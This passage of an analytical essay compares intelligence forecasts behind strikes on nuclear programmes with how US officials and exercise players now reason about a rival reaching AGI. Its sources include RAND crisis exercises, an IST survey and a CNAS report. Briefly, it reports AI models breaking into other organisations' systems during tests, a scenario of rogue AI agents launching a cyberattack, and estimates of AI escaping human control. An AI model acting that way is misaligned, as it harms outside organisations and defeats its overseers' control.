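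Reporters at the briefing found the last line hard to understand, and one asked whether the Americans had told Israel that they had low confidence in the weapons programme. The officials answered that they did believe the reactor was for weapons, because it had no power lines and seemed ill-suited to research. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* noted that they gave few details about why it was ill-suited. But the officials had found no plant for extracting plutonium from the fuel and no work on a bomb. "Low confidence" meant that they were relying on inference, even though the president's advisers were fairly sure of the conclusion.

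In his memoir, *Decision Points*, Bush says he told the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies said it had a weapons programme. His government preferred diplomacy backed by the threat of force. Israel considered a nuclear-armed Syria a threat to its existence, and destroyed the reactor on 6 September, before Syria had loaded any fuel. The two governments had exchanged intelligence about the site, so their different decisions owed more to what each thought it could lose by waiting than to differences in what they knew.

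Syria did not retaliate. It demolished and buried what was left, and the White House (2008) said this strengthened its belief that the reactor was not peaceful. American officials kept quiet for seven months, partly because they feared publicity would provoke Syria to strike back. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, concluded that the building was very likely a reactor. Nobody has publicly proved what Syria meant to do with it.

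In May 2005 Bush's intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In a November 2007 estimate for Bush they stated, also with high confidence, that Iran had halted its weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. New intelligence had come in earlier in 2007, and analysts had checked whether Iran might have planted it. The agencies now thought Iran was less determined to develop nuclear weapons than they had judged in 2005.

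The halt applied to work on the design of a weapon and to secret work on uranium. Iran was still enriching uranium openly, which would determine how soon it could have a bomb. The agencies had moderate confidence that it would probably be able to make enough for a weapon sometime between 2010 and 2015, a forecast that had hardly changed. But the estimate opened with the halt, and when the White House published the main findings, public discussion was almost entirely about that. Bush called the opening "eye-popping" and complained that support for sanctions faded. In his memoir, he asked how he could have explained an attack on a country that his own agencies said had no active weapons programme.

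A confidence level does not show how important a judgement is. Stephen Hadley, George W. Bush's national security adviser, later suggested showing the president a pie chart with larger slices for the questions that mattered more. Iran's uranium enrichment would have had a larger slice than its weapon design work.

Bush wondered whether the agencies had underestimated Iran because they were afraid of repeating their mistake over Iraq. The analysts did change their methods because of Iraq, just as the surprise of 1991 had made them suspicious in 2002. But senior intelligence officials repeated the main finding on Iran many times up to early 2012, and newer information tended to confirm it.

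### Iran in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the agencies still did not think Iran was building a nuclear weapon, and that Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, had not reauthorised the programme suspended in 2003. She also said that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons. By June, according to the IAEA, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from the level used in bombs. The forecast therefore depended almost entirely on whether Khamenei ordered a bomb. If he did, Iran could probably have the material for one within weeks, though it would need longer to build a weapon that a missile could carry.

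Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. A few days before the American strikes, reporters reminded President Trump of Gabbard's testimony. He said he didn't care what she had said and that he thought Iran was very close to having a weapon. Gabbard then said that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks to months if it decided to. This was compatible with her earlier statement but sounded much more alarming.

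The American agencies disagreed about how long the attack had delayed Iran's programme. An early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment, which soon leaked, estimated with low confidence that the delay was a few months. The CIA thought that rebuilding the main sites would take years, and the Pentagon settled on a delay of up to two years. Iran stopped cooperating with the inspectors, who could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was. As at Osirak, the attack destroyed known sites and made whatever remained harder to monitor.

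The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, in a much wider campaign that killed Khamenei. American forecasts of Iran's intentions had relied heavily on what he had and had not ordered, so his death made those forecasts less useful.

### Which programmes states attack

Sarah Kreps, who wants rivals to see more of each other's AI, earlier worked with Matthew Fuhrmann on *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, a study of every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that states were more likely to do so if the two countries had fought before, if the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and if the two countries' foreign policies were far apart. They interpret these factors as signs of how threatening the bomb would seem.

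The strongest evidence for this concerns past fighting. FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a catalogue of attempts to repeat published studies, gives past fighting a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. A later team got the same figures using Fuhrmann and Kreps's own data and code, which confirms the calculation but does not test the original choice or classification of cases.

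Attacks on nuclear programmes are uncommon. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when someone targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons. Some took place in wars that had already begun, such as Iraq's raids on Iran's unfinished Bushehr reactor in the 1980s. An attacker already at war faces many of the consequences that would deter a peacetime attack.

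Fuhrmann and Kreps found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor international condemnation deterred attacks. This is hard to reconcile with North Korea in 1994, when the expected toll of a war weighed heavily against a strike. The discrepancy may be partly because their data include attacks that governments considered as well as those they carried out. A government can plan to bomb a dangerous neighbour's reactor and then drop the plan because of the likely response. Their three factors also can't explain who was attacked in the cases above. China and North Korea were autocracies that had fought the United States and were deeply hostile to it, as was Iraq in 2003. The factors may explain which programmes a government considers attacking, while other considerations decide whether it goes ahead.

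### Whether confidence decided anything

| Case | What the intelligence showed | Time to a weapon | Decision | What happened or came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Reactor certain, purpose disputed | Years | Attack | Iraq began a secret programme |
| United States and China, 1964 | Bomb programme certain, type of bomb wrong | Weeks by September | No attack | Test in October 1964 |
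| United States and North Korea, 1994 | Better than even chance of one or two bombs | Possibly none | No attack | Test in 2006 |
| United States and Iraq, 2003 | Nuclear programme disputed, date of a bomb moderate confidence | Five to seven years | Invasion | Programme had ended in 1991 |
| United States and Syria, 2007 | Reactor high confidence, weapons purpose low | Unknown | No attack | Very likely a reactor |
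| Israel and Syria, 2007 | Largely the same evidence | Unknown | Attack | Syria did not retaliate |
| United States and Iran, 2007 | Halt in weapons work, high confidence | Material between 2010 and 2015 | No attack | Finding held up |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025 | No decision to build, according to American agencies | Material within weeks of a decision | Attack | Length of delay disputed |

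Governments have attacked rivals without high confidence that they were building a bomb. American agencies had only moderate confidence in their forecast of an Iraqi bomb and low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, and in 2025 they thought that Iran was not building a weapon. High confidence did not always lead to an attack either. The United States expected China's nuclear test and let it happen. Nor did governments attack when a bomb was closest. The United States attacked Iraq, which was supposedly at least five years from a weapon in 2002, but not North Korea, which might already have had one in 1994.

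Confidence did matter to Bush in 2007. He cited what his agencies would and would not conclude as a reason not to attack Syria or Iran, though a dissent over Iraq had not stopped him in 2003. By 2007 the failure in Iraq had made it politically much harder to act on uncertain intelligence, and he was already fighting two wars. A government reluctant to fight may find low confidence a good reason to hold back, while an eager one can usually find an agency, an ally or a conditional forecast that supports it.

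Feasibility and the likely response distinguish the strikes from the cases of restraint better than confidence in the intelligence does. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had a single exposed reactor and could do little to Israel in return. Israel had threatened Iran for years, but by June 2025 it had badly damaged Iran's air defences and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah, which made an attack easier and retaliation less frightening. North Korea could shell Seoul in retaliation. An attack on China might have missed important plants, and the United States would have had to act without Soviet support. These judgements were also forecasts, and some were wrong. In 2003 the Bush administration expected Iraq to be far easier to occupy than it was.

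The leader's view of the rival mattered as much. Begin and Olmert each saw a mortal threat in a reactor that had never run. Kennedy saw one in the Chinese bomb, but Johnson's advisers came to expect a cautious China, and this did more to prevent an attack than any change in the estimated date of the test. Intelligence agencies can photograph a reactor and measure its cooling pipes, but they have much less evidence of what a rival's leaders will do once they have the bomb, which was the question on which Kennedy's and Johnson's advisers disagreed.

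## What officials and exercise participants now believe about AI and power

In the model, a forecast does the most harm when a government is worried but would not yet attack, and the most good when it already would. Burdette and Demelash tied the danger to leaders' beliefs about AGI, so it matters how many people in government hold those beliefs. Researchers can't ask Donald Trump or Xi Jinping how likely a rival's AI is to dominate his country, but they can watch officials act out an AI crisis and survey the people who advise leaders.

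### Acting out an AGI crisis

RAND runs two-hour exercises called "Day After AGI". Rich Girven of RAND reported in October 2025 that his team had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, for more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to about 13 players a run. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now says it has run hundreds of simulations.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which China might reach AGI first. Players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company says it has crossed a performance threshold that it considers AGI, and asks the government for direct support. The group, guided by someone playing the national security adviser, advises the president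 on how to respond.

Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they took options that might help American AI but make relations with China less stable. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended holding back Chinese progress or speeding up American progress. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

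An aggressive response need not mean an attack. To speed up American companies, players often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving the companies access to classified data. These measures look more like the build-up Nitze recommended in 1950 than the war Moltke wanted, as one would expect from people who think their country can still stay ahead.

The exercise also can't show that the belief caused the recommendation. Players brought their own views of AGI, and someone who already distrusted China might find it easy to believe that China would gain a lasting advantage. Similarly, Moltke was calling for war before he could cite the Russian army programme to justify it.

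The players had trouble deciding what to believe because both claims in front of them were doubtful. China might miss its 12-month target, and a company asking for government help has a reason to exaggerate. Players wanted a better forecast of the shift in power, one that would let the government quickly judge whether AGI would bring a durable advantage and what its holder could do with it.

They also disagreed about how long they had to respond, partly because they defined AGI differently. Two advisers could therefore accept the same forecast of AI progress and still expect the strike window to close at different times. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, models two rival governments as having the same information and the same view of AGI's benefits and risks, but in Two Moonshots even people advising the same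 president held different views.

### What practitioners expect

Exercises show what people recommend when a scenario assumes that AGI is near, while a survey can show how many people expect it to be near. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, reports the answers of 111 people who work on national security. Of these, 87 percent had served in the US government, for a median of ten years, and nearly half of the current and former officials had worked in the Defense Department.

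IST described AGI to respondents as human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Their median date for AGI was 2032; 63 percent expected it by the end of that year and 80 percent by 2035. The median respondent expected superintelligence about five years after AGI, although 20 said that step would never happen.

The people who gave these answers probably saw AI as more important than the rest of the government did. IST invited 350 people through its professional networks and recommendations from those networks, and more than 93 percent of participants had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who see AI as an important issue. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, supported the survey.

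The respondents thought most of their colleagues were less convinced. Nearly all who commented on the subject said the national security community underestimated the pace of AI progress. One wrote that it "does not yet feel the AGI", which is close to what Clark meant by leaders who are not yet "AGI-pilled". Others thought the government overestimated AI in some areas, especially how easily armed forces could use it.

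If the respondents are right about their colleagues, the American government is more like the patient state in the model than the fearful one. A forecast that everyone trusted could then raise the risk of an attack, because it would remove a lot of doubt. But in the model, this happens only if the forecast also shows a large loss of American power, and most of IST's questions about dates don't cover who will get AGI first.

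The answers below come closest to the question of war.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Effect of AI on the risk of US-China escalation | Raise it 54%, reduce it 7%, uncertain 27%, other 12% |
| How AI will change conflict | Unsure 32%, new great-power conflict 23%, more regional conflicts 19%, no significant change 15% |
| Reliable warning signs before AGI | Confident 39%, sceptical 39% |
| Speed or safety in AI development | Balanced 38%, speed 29%, safety 32% |
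| Arms control for AI-enabled weapons | In favour 61%, against 10%, uncertain 17% |

A majority expected AI to make escalation between the United States and China more likely. Most of those who answered "other" said it would depend on how the two countries used AI, which was ahead, and how the balance changed over time. These are the factors that matter in a theory of preventive war, but only about one respondent in eight qualified their answer this way.

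The majority may have been thinking of an unintended war. Respondents ranked the danger that AI would speed up operations beyond human commanders' control as the greatest military risk. Of the 42 who answered the questions on nuclear weapons, 62 percent put mistaken or ambiguous AI warnings among their top three risks, and the outcome they feared most was a nuclear war that nobody intended. These fears are closer to the misreading that worries Kreps than to a deliberate preventive attack.

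Respondents also worried about the loss of American superiority, which ranked third among military risks, behind weapons that kill without human authorisation. The rankings are a rough guide, because respondents could choose only from the options IST listed, and everyone saw them in the same order.

Respondents were evenly split over warning signs. This split matters because a government that expects a clear warning can wait for it before attacking. Only 5 percent were very confident that the signs would appear, and respondents said the government had no process for acting on a sign that AI was escaping control.

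Most practitioners wanted the United States to pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons, but they rated international coordination the least effective way to prevent an AI catastrophe. Some supporters of arms control worried about enforcement, the same problem that prevents a settlement in Fearon's account.

### Whether AI would weaken nuclear deterrence

A forecast that a rival will become dominant frightens a nuclear power mainly if its leaders doubt that their weapons will still protect them. In the nuclear section of the survey, 76 percent of respondents expected AI to affect nuclear deterrence or strategic stability, and 12 percent expected no significant change. Expecting an effect does not mean they expected deterrence to fail. Some thought AI might strengthen it, and several hoped that AI would help governments check each other's compliance with treaties.

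*AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), describes one way that missile submarines could lose their ability to hide. In its scenario, AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030, so by 2040 scientists would have made about a century's progress. The last of the 12 nuclear missile submarines that the United States is now planning would not yet have gone on its first patrol, but the science of finding submarines would already be 50 years ahead of where planners expected it to be at the end of that submarine's working life.

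Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration and avoid predicting dates. It assumes that faster science quickly becomes working equipment, which Fearon and Weisiger doubt. But an official who took it seriously would have reason to think nuclear weapons might stop guaranteeing a country a minimum share of the future, and would be much more alarmed by a rival's lead.

Pruet and colleagues also interviewed senior national security leaders, and none was confident they could predict how AI would affect international security. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who co-wrote the foreword to the IST survey, described decision-makers who hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. Another interviewee thought more information would not be enough, because officials had a "visceral belief gap". Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary, doubted that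 the armed forces could absorb AI quickly, however good it became.

A forecaster who wants to reassure or warn a government has to be believed as well as right. Respondents to the IST survey thought this would be hard, because the government can't test AI systems well on its own and depends on companies for its information. An accurate forecast may change little if officials discount everything the companies say, but officials who trust the companies too much could react to a sales pitch as though it were intelligence.

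### Fear of a rival and fear of the technology

Two Moonshots suggests that alarming news about AI can push officials in opposite directions. Fear that China would dominate made players more aggressive, while fear that AI would endanger everyone made them more willing to cooperate with China. Both fears can rise when AI improves faster than expected.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds a similar contrast in a series of games between the United States and China. In the simplest game, both countries would grow most by cooperating, but each does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does. Adding powerful new weapons and the possibility of a first strike makes things worse, while adding dangers that grow over time and threaten both countries can make cooperation possible. Abraham and colleagues likewise find that cooperation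 is more stable when governments think the risks of AGI outweigh the advantage of getting it first.

A large enough shared danger could make a rising state keep an agreed cap on its AI programme without any outside threat. With the earlier numbers, keeping the cap would leave the state 0.6 of a future worth 4, or 2.4 units, while breaking it would raise the state's share to 0.9, worth 3.6. If breaking the cap also risked a catastrophe that destroyed the whole future, the state would keep it once that risk passed one in three.

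The median practitioner in the IST survey put the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years at 33 percent, almost exactly that figure. But losing control of AI need not destroy everything, and only 26 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2050. If the risk were 5 percent, breaking the cap would still be worth about 3.4 units to the rising state, so it would need some other reason to keep its promise.

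Fear of the technology could also lead to an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage a rival partly because the rival might lose control of its AI. IST stopped collecting answers on 15 July 2026, just before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, so practitioners may be more worried about losing control now than when they answered.

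### How far apart the forecasts are

The practitioners' median date for AGI, 2032, matches the Metaculus forecast of October 2032. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues read this closeness to professional forecasts as a sign that different groups are seeing the same progress, and they also point to the AI Futures Project, a research group that expects rapid change. But the expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute, where two of the IST report's four authors work, had a median of 2050.

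The institute's panel used a demanding definition of AGI, which accounts for some of the 18-year gap but probably not all of it, since IST's definition was demanding too. People who work on AI policy, follow the companies closely and chose to answer a survey about AI may expect faster progress than economists or computer scientists who answered a general one.

Several IST respondents wrote that their own forecast timelines had shortened in recent months, so even the practitioners' date is provisional.

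An 18-year disagreement about when AGI will arrive is enough to reverse the decision in the earlier example of a state choosing when to strike. That state already thought an attack worthwhile, and it struck at once if its window had more than a 7.5 percent chance of closing each year. Suppose the window closes when the rival gets AGI. An even chance of that by the end of 2032 means an average risk of about 11 percent a year, so the state would strike now, whereas an even chance by 2050 means about 3 percent a year, so it would wait.

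Few officials would put a forecast into a formula, and a nuclear power would need a much stronger reason to attack than the one in this example. But two well-informed groups of Americans, asked in the same year, gave dates on either side of the line, and a government that averaged them would get a date that neither group believes.

Some officials also find it hard to state their uncertainty. IST asked each respondent for the years by which AGI had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of arriving, which should run from earliest to latest. Two people gave them in reverse order, and 17 gave them in no consistent order. IST kept only the 50 percent dates from these respondents. A government that asks advisers for a range may get similarly inconsistent answers, even though the width of the range affects how long it can safely wait.

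### Preparing to stop China

Some American analysts, whatever date they expect for AGI, think the United States should decide in advance what it would do if China were about to reach it first. In *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 CNAS report, former White House official Jacob Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks what the two countries would do. He considers four situations: both are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, only one has it, and both have it. He warns that these situations might be hard to tell apart, because nobody may be able to tell when AGI arrives.

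He recommends that the government run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He also wants it to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China develops it first. At an online event about the report, he said that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures such as espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centres.

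The report recommends tracking both what goes into building AGI and when leading AI systems pass important levels of performance. Tracking performance would be harder, because a laboratory can pass a threshold in secret.

Even perfect monitoring of China's progress towards AGI would miss much of the evidence needed to justify an attack. Stokes argues that a country with AGI might still fail to turn it into wealth, military strength or influence. To succeed, it would have to use AGI for valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives. So a president would need evidence that China was close to AGI, what it could do with it and how quickly. The president would also want to know what Chinese leaders intended, which was the hardest question about nuclear programmes.

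There is some tension between doubting that AGI would bring dominance and preparing to prevent it by force. But preparing for something unlikely through a planning exercise takes few resources, and the exercise might persuade officials that an attack would fail or do too much damage. Stokes also recommends diplomatic channels with China that would cover AGI. He expects both rivalry and the need for coordination to persist, and thinks governments will have to manage the tension between them.

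Global Times, a newspaper run by the Chinese Communist Party, responded harshly, comparing talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism. It stressed CNAS's close ties to the American government and suggested that such ideas could become official policy. It noted that China and the United States are both nuclear powers and wrote that China "will not let this fantasy succeed".

The editorial called the idea a "preemptive strike", though an attack to stop a country from reaching AGI first would be preventive. Whichever term is used, Chinese planners who read the editorial or the CNAS report itself would have another reason to harden their data centres or hide new ones, which would make Chinese progress harder to stop or monitor.

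An exercise a government runs in private does less of this damage. But a secret plan can't deter anyone, and Hendrycks and colleagues want states to understand each other's threats clearly before a crisis. Washington would have to choose how much to tell its rival.

### What Chinese leaders may believe

The Global Times editorial is about the use of force and doesn't discuss whether AGI would make one country dominant or whether China is trying to build it. As a public statement in a party newspaper, it is better evidence of what the party wants readers to think than of what its strategists tell each other.

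Stokes examined China's policy through four interpretations and concluded that it was a messy mixture of them all. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it doesn't guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and he thinks it may never do so. According to JPMorganChase, the United States is betting that the most advanced models will bring a strategic advantage that nobody can challenge, while China is betting that it will gain more by using AI widely, especially in manufacturing and other physical work. Delaney's impression that influential Chinese people are sceptical about superintelligence is consistent with these accounts.

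These are all outsiders' interpretations, and Chinese leaders could sincerely promote wide adoption while worrying about AGI in private. If the interpretations are right, neither government may see itself as the declining state. Suppose they have equal power and each expects its share to rise to 0.7. Their expectations can't both come true, but each values peace at 3.3 units or more ($0.5 + 4 \times 0.7$) and war at only 2, so neither wants to attack.

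Two states that are both overconfident about their future keep the peace here, although overconfidence about winning a war made states more likely to fight in the earlier case. An accurate forecast that both trusted would show at least one of them that it was wrong. If that state learned that its share would fall to 0.1, it could get at most 1.4 by staying at peace and would prefer war. Shared forecasts would then be dangerous for these states in the same way as for two states that might each win a race.

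Chinese leaders may change their minds about AI's importance without any forecast from their own analysts. They can see American companies investing heavily in AI and American think tanks discussing whether to use force to keep China from getting AGI first. A sceptical official in Beijing might reason that the Americans would not consider such risks over a technology that didn't matter. American alarm could persuade Chinese officials that AI matters, a belief that makes a strike more likely.

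### From advice to a decision

Players in an exercise advise an imaginary president. If their advice is reckless, nobody dies and they don't have to defend it to Congress or an ally, so they may take more risks than they would in office. They may instead be more cautious because colleagues are watching. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness".

All six runs of Two Moonshots also used a scenario in which AGI was supposedly at most a year away, whereas the median practitioner expects it in 2032. Real officials would probably see the evidence build up over months, and would have time to doubt it, negotiate or prepare. RAND has used other scenarios for other dangers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. *Infinite Potential—Insights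 from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs, with 119 participants, about a pandemic caused by a virus that AI helped to design.

Leaders also ignore advice. In 2025 Trump dismissed his intelligence chief's testimony that Iran was not building a bomb, and in 1950 the Air Force suspended a general who seemed too eager to attack the Soviet Union. Knowing the median adviser's views would have helped little in predicting either decision, and the same may be true of advisers' beliefs about AGI.

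A better exercise could still test how a forecast affects advice. Researchers would randomly assign groups to receive either a confident forecast of Chinese dominance or an uncertain one, and keep everything else the same. Six runs, three with each forecast, would be too few. If three groups recommended an attack, there would be a one in 20 chance that all three had received the confident forecast, even if the forecast had no effect. With ten runs divided equally and five groups recommending an attack, the chance that all five had received the confident forecast would be one in 252.

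Groups of Americans might respond differently from groups of Chinese officials, who may start with different beliefs about AI and may be the ones facing a decline. An exercise designer could also give some groups an effective way to catch up. The historical cases suggest having a way to catch up might matter more than how certain the forecast is.
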